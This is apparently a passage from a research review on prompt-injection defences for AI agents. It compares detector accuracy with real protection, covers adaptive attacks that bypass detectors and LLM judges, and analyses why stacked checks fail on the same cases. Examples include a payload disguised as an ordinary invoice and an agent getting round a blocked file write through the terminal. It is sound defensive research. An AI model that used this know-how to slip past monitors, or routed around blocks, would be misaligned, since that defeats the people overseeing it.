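Some agent software hardly changes safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average score fell by 0.8 percentage points when the software had the model reason in steps, and by the same amount when it used several agents. It fell by 7.3 points when the software split each question into parts for separate model calls.

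Much of that larger fall seems to have occurred because the software often left the multiple-choice options out of the separate calls, so the model answered an open question instead. Even without such software, switching between multiple-choice and open questions moved most of the scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats needed different scoring methods. The average also combined opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, the split design lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19.

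Gringras also rescored replies using keyword matching instead of a language-model judge to detect refusals. Relying on the keyword scores would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Cartagena and Teixeira also used phrase matching to identify refusals, so their count of 219 may depend partly on which phrases they chose. That choice doesn't affect the results for forbidden tool calls in those runs, because a program checked the calls directly.

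## Does a detector's accuracy predict how well the agent is protected?

A model that refuses malicious instructions in chat may still follow them once it has tools, so many developers try to block malicious text before the model reads it. They usually use a detector, often a small classifier trained on clean and malicious examples. Detectors are inexpensive, require no changes to the model, and come with accuracy figures that look easy to interpret.

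### Alarms and thresholds

A detector in an agent scores each tool result before the software adds it to the model's context, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The developer decides whether the software then stops the task and asks a person, deletes the whole result, or removes only the suspicious passage. For the furniture maker, deleting the price list protects the bank details but leaves the clerk without the payment terms.

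Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives (clean results flagged as attacks) but increases missed attacks, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Liu tested PIGuard, an open detector, on a mix of clean and injected tool results from AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the injected results but flagged 20% of the clean ones. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the clean results, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones.

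A detector that flags only 1% of clean tool results can still raise more false alarms than correct ones when payloads are rare. Suppose one tool result in a thousand contains a payload, and a detector catches 80% of payloads and flags 1% of clean results. Out of 100,000 results, it will raise 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers with instructions inserted, with false alarms held to the same 1%. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. Liu tested it only on attack strings missing from that data, but inserted them in the same kinds of document. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacker instructions in *INJECAGENT*, as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of the results with instructions from its training data and 56% of those with new ones,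 so training on the wording did not improve detection in an unfamiliar format.

Thresholds don't carry over reliably between types of input either. Biswas set a threshold for ProtectAI-v2 that flagged 1% of clean standalone prompts, but the same threshold flagged 40% of clean emails and tables.

### False alarms over a whole task

To find out how false alarms would affect an agent, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the 339 clean tool results. One alarm is enough to interrupt a task, and 59.8% of the tasks had at least one. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill, and PIGuard gave the message confirming the new password the maximum score of 1.00.

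The share of results a detector flags doesn't determine the share of tasks it affects. Prompt Guard 1, a detector from Meta, flagged slightly more results than ProtectAI v2 (31.9% against 30.1%) but affected fewer tasks (53.6% against 69.1%), because more of its alarms fell in the same tasks. Task length also matters, since longer tasks give more chances for an alarm. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each clean result, a task with 50 clean results has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

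Developers can measure a detector's false positive rate without running any attacks, and the measurement seems to transfer between agent benchmarks. Liu repeated the test on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. The rankings of fifteen detectors by false positive rate were fairly similar on AgentDojo and τ-bench (τ = 0.67), while the rankings by detection were not (τ = 0.28). False positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on agent benchmarks well. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

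### Are the missed payloads the dangerous ones?

A payload that the detector misses does no harm if the model ignores it. In Biswas's test, two small models followed the instructions the detector missed about as often as those it caught, but a much larger test with human attackers gave a different result.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Contestants knew which defences were in use and could try as often as they liked. Of 208,095 distinct payloads, about 29,000 triggered the tool call, but only about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. Payloads that the detectors caught triggered the call substantially more often than payloads they missed, so multiplying the miss rate by the model's overall rate of compliance would overstate the risk here.

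Contestants who disguised their instructions may also have made them harder for the model to follow. Some undetected emails may have been harmless trials, which would widen the gap. A fixed test set can't show whether missed payloads are weaker than caught ones, because that depends on who writes them and how.

### Seven detectors in front of one agent

The best direct comparison of miss rates with compromise comes from Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose language model whether a tool result contains an injected instruction. If it does, the model copies out the instruction, and the software deletes the matching text and lets the agent continue. Shi and colleagues put this and two other detectors in front of the same GPT-4.1 agent and ran AgentDojo's 629 security cases with four fixed attack templates. The figures are percentages:

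| Detector | False positives | Missed | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53 | 64.27 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 72.02 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 68.68 |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 76.35 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24 | 15.74 | 6.84 | 51.35 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 28.41 | 22.03 | 18.92 | 29.73 |
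| DataSentinel | 0.10 | 48.78 | 38.63 | 46.38 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5, simpler prompt | 0.06 | 60.24 | 34.50 | 70.07 |

Ranking the seven detectors by miss rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by attack success. Only two pairs are in a different order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.81. Two random rankings of seven would agree at least that closely about 0.5% of the time. On this agent, a detector that missed almost nothing gave clearly better protection than one that missed half.

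Small differences in detector accuracy predict protection much less reliably. One of the swaps in rank is between GPT-4o and o4-mini, whose attack success rates differ by two or three cases. (A single success in 629 would be 0.16%, so the 0.08% can't be a simple count.) The DeBERTa classifier's miss rate was only six percentage points higher than that of PromptArmor with GPT-3.5, but it let nearly three times as many attacks succeed. DataSentinel missed fewer payloads than GPT-3.5 with the simpler prompt, but let more attacks succeed.

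Some of this may be because Shi and colleagues averaged the miss rate over the four templates but counted a case as a successful attack if any of the four worked. At the same miss rate, a detector whose misses are spread over many cases will therefore do worse than one that misses the same few cases with every template. Also, five of the seven detectors are versions of PromptArmor, so the agreement might be weaker among unrelated designs.

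The false positive rate predicts utility poorly in this table. DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms, yet the agent completed fewer tasks with it than with no detector. A likely reason is that correct alarms can also keep the agent from finishing its task. If the software discards a whole tool result, the agent loses the data it needed along with the payload. PromptArmor removes only the payload, and with its three better models the agent completed more tasks than it did undefended.

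### Attacks fitted to the defence

All of those templates were static attacks, written without regard to the detector. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks use automated search to improve their payloads, but that defenders still test mainly with handwritten templates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

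*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) turns adaptive testing into a repeatable benchmark. A language model is given a ranked list of earlier payloads and their success rates against the defended agent. It suggests why some worked better than others, writes a new payload, and receives that payload's score. After six rounds, the program keeps the model's best payload. The model is not told which defence is in place, and each payload has to work across several different user requests.

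On an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, static attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard in place, fitted attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time in the banking tasks. A developer who saw only the static result would have thought that PIGuard gave complete protection in return for the drop in completed tasks.

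Three of the detectors in this study also appear in Liu's, so we can check how well Liu's measurements predict the results with a real agent. The last three columns come from Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Injections caught at 1% false positives | Clean tasks with a false alarm | Clean tasks completed | Static attack success | Fitted attack success |
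|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4 | 2.1 | 63.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5 | 69.1 | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 59.8 | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |

The false alarm figures correctly separated the detector that would barely affect the agent's work from the two that would disrupt it, though the actual losses were smaller than the share of tasks with an alarm. The detection figures were misleading, because Prompt Guard 2 caught by far the most injections in Liu's test but gave the agent almost no protection.

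Different thresholds probably explain much of this reversal. Liu held every detector to 1% false positives, but the utility losses in Ma and colleagues' agents imply that PIGuard and ProtectAI had a much higher false positive rate there. These two detectors stopped many attacks by removing a lot of text, both clean and malicious. Prompt Guard 2's default threshold may also be stricter than the one at which it caught 69.4%. Three detectors are too few to estimate how often rankings reverse, but the reversal is a reason not to compare rates measured at different thresholds.

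Choosing a detector by its static rate would also have been a mistake for this agent, because PIGuard had the lowest static rate but ProtectAI held up better against fitted attacks. The fitted rates for the undefended agent and for Prompt Guard 2 are lower than the static ones because Ma and colleagues required each fitted payload to be new. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, static or fitted.

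PIGuard reduced the success of fitted attacks on all five models in the main tests, judged by the fair comparison between fitted attacks with and without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 34.7% to 4.6%, a large gain even though the agent completed about half as many clean tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attack success fell by 36%, from 16.5% to 10.5%, while the number of clean tasks completed fell by 49%. Refusing half of all requests at random would have protected that agent more, with about the same loss of completed tasks.

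The choice of model affects an agent's protection at least as much as the choice of detector. With Prompt Guard 2 in place, the static attack succeeded 54.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 3.6% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's rate was only 0.3% without any detector, so a low rate on that model is no evidence that a detector works. ProtectAI seems to have made Claude more vulnerable, raising the static attack's success rate to 2.8%, or from about 1 case to 11 out of 389. This might be because removing part of a tool result makes the rest look less suspicious to the model. However, each figure comes from a single run.

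### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. A task is fully specified if the furniture maker's clerk gives the agent an amount and an account number. "Pay this supplier's invoice" specifies the action, but the agent has to get the details from a document. With "Do what the supplier's letter asks", the agent has to get the action from the letter too.

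When GPT-4o-mini had no defence, static attacks succeeded in 43% of cases where the task was fully specified, 64% where the details were open, and 88% where the action was open. PIGuard reduced all three rates to zero, but fitted attacks raised them again to 17%, 31% and 54%. Against ProtectAI, fitted attacks succeeded in 4%, 18% and 46% of cases. Only 24 cases left the action open, so the percentages for that group are rough, but the three groups ranked in a similar order for most of the filters and models.

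Detectors struggle with such requests because the user has told the agent to act on the document, so the attacker only has to change the facts in it. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static payload was an explicit command to the assistant, and PIGuard removed it, leaving neither a command nor a bill to pay. The fitted payload contained no command and looked like an ordinary invoice with changed payment details. PIGuard let it through unaltered, and the agent paid the attacker.

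Attack success does not always depend on how much the user delegates. In a set of everyday-assistant tasks from another benchmark, static attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time in all three groups. According to the logs, the agent made similar tool calls whatever the request, so it encountered the payloads about equally often. Still, a detector tested mostly on precise requests may look safer than it will be for users who delegate more. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks with few tasks that depend on outside content favour defences that suppress such content.

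### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can accept these results and still argue that a detector is worth having if it makes each successful attack take enough effort that some attackers give up. Nasr and colleagues don't refute this, because they assumed an attacker with large computing resources and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break.

The email contest gives the reply some support, since attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against a detector based on a language model as against text classifiers. But the difference in accuracy would suggest a much larger effect. The classifiers missed 32–40% of attacks and the language model missed 0.6%, so attackers would have needed more than fifty times as many attempts if they had kept sending the same mix of payloads rather than learning from their failures.

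Evading a detector can also weaken the payload. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacking program PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It began writing payloads that got past PIGuard but were worse at steering the agent. Shi and colleagues used an automated search to tune payloads against PromptArmor. With the detector removed, these payloads succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 70% for payloads tuned on the undefended agent. With PromptArmor in place, the payloads tuned against it succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. That result is strong, but it comes from one search method, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their original tests.

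The extra work for an attacker can be small in absolute terms. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reached 26.0% after two rounds and only 30.8% after twelve, so most of its success came in the first two rounds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested an input screen that combined fixed rules with a language model. The screen protected secrets in a chatbot's instructions, not an agent with tools, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security testing. It first failed in round 39 of an automated attack with ten attempts per round. The undefended chatbot leaked everything almost at once, so the screen helped, but a few hundred automated messages are inexpensive to send.

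Detectors can raise an attacker's costs, but whether the increase deters anyone depends on what an attempt costs and what a success is worth. If an attempt cost ten cents and an attack usually took fifty attempts, a sixfold increase would raise the total cost from $5 to $30, which would hardly discourage someone trying to divert a payment that a furniture maker owes a supplier. The increase matters more if the furniture maker investigates alarms and blocks the supplier account that caused them, because then each failed attempt can end the attack. It matters less if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the detector, as anyone can with an open model such as PIGuard.

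## Do the miss rates of stacked checks multiply?

Because attackers can get past most single defences, security guides recommend putting several checks in a row. Chu, for example, advises "multiple independent controls at different layers", such as filters on tool output, restrictions on what tools can do, and human review of irreversible actions.

The case for stacking checks usually rests on multiplying their miss rates, which works only if the attacks that get past one check are no harder for the next to catch. If one check misses 10% of attacks and another misses 10% of those the first lets through, only 1% get past both. A third check of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%. If the attacks that get past the first check are also harder for the second, two checks that each miss 10% of all attacks will together miss more than 1%, and at worst the full 10%.

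*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that multiplies the miss rates of stacked checks, then warns that the checks can fail together rather than independently. If an attacker writes in transliterated Telugu, the classifiers that screen the input and the output may both be unable to parse the text. Multiplying miss rates measured in English would then understate the risk in India.

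### A product of four estimates

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, relying on the multiplication argument. For an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, Patil estimates that a meaning-based filter misses 30% of attempts, a conversation-risk tracker 15%, an anomaly detector 20%, and human reviewers 5%. The product is 0.045%, or about one attempt in 2,200. Patil based the four rates on literature about other systems rather than measuring them on these layers.

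Patil acknowledges that the first three layers all depend on understanding the same text, and offers a correction:

combined rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (highest miss rate)^ρ

Here ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete dependence. Patil's table gives combined miss rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for ρ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. A stack can never miss more than its best layer does, which here is 5%, so the table's 8.2% is impossible, as is the 30% that the formula gives when ρ is 1. Even a sound formula would need a measured value of ρ, and Patil had none.

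Patil's simulation of four of the layers shows some dependence between their misses. On 416 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the filter missed 29.1% and the anomaly detector missed 83.2%. Multiplying these rates gives 24.2%, but the stack missed 28.8%, because the anomaly detector caught only about one request the filter had missed. This is expected, since the anomaly detector partly uses scores the filter has already computed.

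### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often five gates miss the same harmful tool calls. The test set has 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them labeled "block". One gate searches the text of each action for 174 patterns. The other four are LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). The judges did not see the human-written description of each action, which often gave away the threat.

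Each gate could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a person. Yang scored the results twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses. Referrals count as catches in the figures here unless stated otherwise.

The rule gate missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If these rates multiply, both should miss 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%, or seven. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so Haiku and Opus should both miss 1.1%, or about six actions, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rule gate missed 12%, close to its overall rate, while Haiku missed 49%.

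In the furniture maker's agent, the gate misses 10% of the attacker's emails, and the end-to-end rate is 0.36% if all the layers are independent. A second gate that missed 10% of the emails that got past the first would cut the rate to 0.036%. If it missed half of them, as Haiku did, the rate would be 0.18%, five times the rate expected if the miss rates multiplied.

The errors of the rule gate and Opus could still be dependent despite the close match, because seven joint misses out of 560 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang set a standard in advance for declaring the rules independent of the judges, and none of the four pairs met it. The data show no detectable dependence between rules and judges, but they don't rule out a moderate amount.

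### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is how many independent layers it would take to get the same result. The formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two gates, the square root of their product). Haiku and Opus both miss 10.5%, so g is also 10.5%, and

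n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.3.

The two judges together do about as well as 1.3 independent layers that each miss 10.5%. Two independent judges would score 2.

If two gates have equal miss rates, their lowest possible score is 1, which occurs when they miss exactly the same actions. If the rates differ, the lowest possible score is higher. For example, one gate might miss 50% of harmful actions and another 10%. If the weaker gate catches nothing that the stronger one misses, the joint miss rate is 10% and g is 22%, so the pair scores 1.54. Comparing this with 1 would wrongly suggest that the weaker gate contributes something. The score should therefore be compared with its lower limit, which is the logarithm of the lowest miss rate divided by the logarithm of g.

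The results for the rules and the three Claude judges were as follows, with the expected numbers calculated from the separate miss rates:

| Pair | Expected joint misses | Observed joint misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 8 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
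| Haiku and Sonnet | 10 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

The miss rates did not multiply with four judges either. When referrals are counted as misses, 19 actions got past all four, while multiplying their individual miss rates predicts fewer than one. The four judges were therefore equivalent to 1.65 independent layers.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of actions in the test set, and its pairings with the other judges scored between 1.31 and 1.43. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem for language models that grade text. All nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce less than one such case. The paper estimates from the correlations between their errors that the nine models were worth about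 2.2 independent votes.

The pattern of dependence was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, replacing Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 cut that judge's misses from 95 to 21. An earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had missed 38, so how Yang collected the answers probably mattered too. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges still scored 1.2 to 1.4 in the repeat, and the rules paired with one judge still scored 1.9 to 2.2. A team may be able to reuse the finding that judges' misses overlap, but it would need to measure the miss rates again whenever it changes a model.

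### Why separate checks fail on the same cases

Two checks can fail together even if they share no parts. The classic evidence comes from an attempt to make critical software more reliable. Separate teams write versions of the same program, and a vote among the versions decides each output. This method works best if the versions fail independently.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before they ran it on a million more.

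Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A program from the University of California failed on fewer than 0.1% of inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs on which one program from the University of Virginia failed.

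Some of the shared failures came from shared misconceptions. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which isn't always true at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately get the same parts wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already developed a mathematical model of this effect. Applied to security checks, let θ be the chance that a check of a given kind misses a particular attack. If two such checks err independently on each attack, the share of attacks that both miss is the average of θ², which equals

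(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The multiplication argument includes only the first term. It is correct for these checks only if every attack is equally hard to catch.

A mix of easy and hard attacks, like the crude and subtle payloads in the furniture maker's case, can produce about as much overlap as Yang measured. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each of two judges misses 70% of the hard attacks and 4% of the easy ones, or 10.6% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 49% of the hard attacks and 0.16% of the easy ones, or 5.0% overall. This is close to the 5.2% that Haiku and Opus both missed.

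*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it is small if cases that are hard for one method are not especially hard for the other. This could explain why rules and judges combine well in Yang's data, since whether a rule matches the text doesn't depend on how innocent the action looks to a language model.

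Yang estimated how much of the overlap in judges' misses arises because some actions are generally harder to catch, using the number of other gates that missed each action as the measure of difficulty. By this estimate, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which gates Yang used to measure it and how referrals were scored. The rest could reflect a weakness that language models share, or difficulty that this method didn't capture.

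Programs built with different tools can still make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry test produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same error in a geometry problem about the smallest circle around three points.

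Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs per million on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But more than half of the failures came from one bad program, which two others could usually outvote, so the gain would have been smaller if the programs had been equally reliable.

### What a new gate adds

Since judges tend to miss the same actions, a gate's own miss rate may be a poor guide to how much it would add to a stack. Yang tested this by adding either the fourth judge or the rule gate to each possible panel of three judges. With referrals counted as misses, the judges missed 13.3% of harmful actions on average and the rule gate missed 13.9%, so these scores alone give little reason to prefer either. The three-judge panels let through between 19 and 32 of the 560 harmful actions. Of those, the fourth judge caught between 0 and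 13, and the rule gate caught between 17 and 28.

Improving a gate can also leave the stack's miss rate unchanged. An additional pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, a 20% reduction. But the larger rule set caught no more of the actions that the panels missed than the original set did. Nearly all the actions the new rules caught were ones that all four judges had already caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions when used alone, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each panel missed.

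These results come from one rule pack that newly caught fewer than 20 actions, so other packs may do better. To find out whether a new gate is worth adding, a team has to test it on the actions its existing gates let through.

Extra checks also cause more false alarms if each one can block an action by itself. Patil calculates that the stack in *CivicShield* would wrongly refuse 7.8% of legitimate requests, based on estimated false positive rates of 0.5% to 3.5% for five of its layers. In simulation, four layers flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations and prompts. Patil reduced this to 2.9% by requiring further evidence before blocking, such as a second layer's agreement or repeated warnings in the same conversation.

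But requiring further evidence undermines the multiplication argument, because an attack can then succeed without getting past every layer. In the simulation, the four layers flagged 72.9% of attacks but blocked only 29.3%. Patil's design would send the attacks that were flagged but not blocked to further checks and human monitoring, which the simulation did not include. A comparison table in the paper lists the 72.9% flag rate beside a 2.9% false positive rate that counts only blocks.

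### Counting a referral as a catch

A gate's miss rate also depends on whether the actions it refers to a person count as caught or missed. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other gates referred between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate gate if referrals count as catches, missing 1.4% of harmful actions, but it missed 9.8% if they count as misses, not much less than Opus at 10.9%.

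Changing the scoring reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 of the 26 actions that the three Claude judges together let through, but it had blocked 13 and referred the other 8. Counting referrals as catches also made judges from different companies look more independent than they were, because GPT-5.5 was the only non-Anthropic judge in the main comparison.

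The right scoring depends on whether someone reviews the referrals, and how well. If a clerk at the furniture maker approved half of the harmful actions that GPT-5.5 referred, the model's effective miss rate would be about 5.6%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he couldn't measure how much protection the referrals would provide.

### Unfamiliar actions and determined attackers

The rule gate missed 13.4% of harmful actions overall, but its miss rate varied widely across the three collections of test actions. Yang had previously developed the rules, and most of the test actions came from the same project. One collection had been used to tune the rules, and when actions in another exposed a gap, the developers added a rule to fill it. The gate missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two collections. The third collection covered areas such as cloud identity and databases,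 for which the standard rules were not designed, and the gate missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%.

A gate that misses half of all harmful actions still lets through half of what a judge misses, even if their errors are unrelated. With only 87 actions, it is also hard to tell whether the errors are unrelated. The rules and one judge scored 1.75 to 2.05 multiplication-equivalent layers on this collection (with referrals counted as misses), but the lower limits were 1.54 to 1.73.

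Yang also tested the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, and every gate missed most of them. Rules with a judge scored a little under halfway from their lower limits to full independence, while pairs of judges scored only 11% to 19% of the way. Combining rules with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but multiplying the miss rates would have underestimated how often both kinds of pair missed. Yang did not test gates that enforce a fixed policy by design instead of looking for suspicious text.

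All of these actions were written in advance, and no attacker adapted them to the gates. The rules are public, so an attacker could reword an action until none of them matched. If the rewording didn't change how often Opus missed the actions, the joint miss rate for the rules and Opus would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, the rate for Opus alone. An attacker could also include text meant to persuade the judges, and the same text might work on judges that make similar mistakes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) likewise found that layered safeguards on chatbots did not fail independently, and that measuring them one at a time understated what the full stack let through.

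Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, provide a small check on a running system, in which six agents work together on financial documents. They tested four defences separately and in combination, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. Multiplying the fractions of attacks that remained under each defence gives these predictions:

| Attack arrives through | No added defence | Predicted with all four | Observed with all four |
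|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The combined defences did better than predicted against three kinds of attack and worse against the fourth. Each difference is only about two to four attacks, so this is weak evidence for or against independence. Paul and Nandy also report the highest success rate among three models for each attack, so the separate and combined results may come from different models. Their overall figure of 4.2% with all four defences doesn't match the rates for the four kinds of attack, which average 3.2% when weighted by the number of tests.

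Yang's gates judged each action once, with no running agent that could respond to a block. In Han's experiments, the Hermes agent often got around a blocked file write by using the terminal instead. A rule might stop the original call and miss the substitute, while a judge might do the reverse. An agent that can keep trying needs to find only one version of the action that gets past both, so the joint miss rate for single actions may understate how often the agent will succeed.

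## When does a guarantee about one layer hold for the whole agent?

An agent that keeps trying may get past checks that have to recognise harmful actions, so some developers instead build a layer that applies a fixed rule to every action. If the furniture maker's software can send data only to addresses in the company's supplier register, it will refuse the attacker's "verification" address however the attacker words the payload and however often the agent tries. This is the strongest case for component-level evidence, because a fact about one layer could limit the harm the whole agent can do.

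### Complete mediation and noninterference

Complete mediation means that every action goes through the check. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the idea to security research of the 1970s. A 1972 report by James Anderson described a "reference monitor", which checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. The furniture maker's email gate did not provide complete mediation, because the agent could also send the bank details out in a web link. The developers would have to apply the same rule to every tool that can send data out, or remove the tools they can't cover.

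Noninterference means that untrusted text cannot change which actions the agent takes. One can check this by running the agent twice with the same request and company records, once with the genuine price list and once with the attacker's paragraph added. The clerk asked for a summary, so both runs should search, read and answer. If the second run also looks up the bank details, noninterference has failed. Because model output is partly random, the check should compare the probability of each action over many runs.

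An agent can have complete mediation without noninterference. With the supplier register in place, a payload could still make the agent send a rude email to a registered supplier, because the rule permits that call. Full noninterference would prevent this, but also a lot of useful work, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads.

### Describing a boundary and enforcing one

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define a version of noninterference that leaves room for permitted influence. Let Bad be a forbidden event, such as revealing a secret. Let o be a document that the attacker has altered, and o₀ a harmless document with the same permitted information. The agent satisfies the definition up to a margin ε if

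|P(Bad | o) − P(Bad | o₀)| ≤ ε

for every altered document that a realistic attacker could produce. With ε = 0, the attacker's text makes no difference to the chance of the forbidden event.

The benchmark turns this into three games. The attacker tries to make the model print a marker word, reveal another customer's secret, or select a forbidden tool. Each game has eight attacks with harmless counterparts, and Alpay and Alpay ran them on two very small Qwen3 models with six setups. The table gives successful attacks out of 16, calculated from the reported rates:

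| Setup | Marker word | Other customer's secret | Forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Labels around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Pattern filter | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other customers' secrets removed | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Forbidden tool names removed | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined defences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels mark where untrusted text begins and ends, with an instruction to treat it as data, but they don't enforce that boundary. Attacks succeeded 21 times with the labels and 18 times without them, so the labels gave no overall protection. Removing the forbidden content before the model reads it does enforce a boundary. This stopped the matching attack completely but had no effect on the others. With other customers' secrets removed, the model still chose the forbidden tool every time.

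The test's design makes these zeros almost inevitable. An attack counts as successful only if an exact string appears in the output, and the defence has deleted that string from the input, so the model would have to generate it without having seen it. A paraphrased secret would not count as a leak. The models also had no working tools, so "selecting" a tool meant writing its name or a marker linked to it.

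The benchmark's more general result is a formula for the ceiling. Let q be the probability that forbidden content stays visible after filtering, δ the probability that the model produces the forbidden action without seeing that content, and r the miss rate of a check on proposed actions. Then

P(harm) ≤ r × (q + (1 − q) × δ).

If q is 2%, δ is 0.1% and r is 10%, the ceiling is 0.21%. As in the furniture maker's chain, r must be measured on the harmful actions the agent actually proposes. A fixed rule can avoid this problem by making r zero for every action it forbids.

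### How CaMeL works

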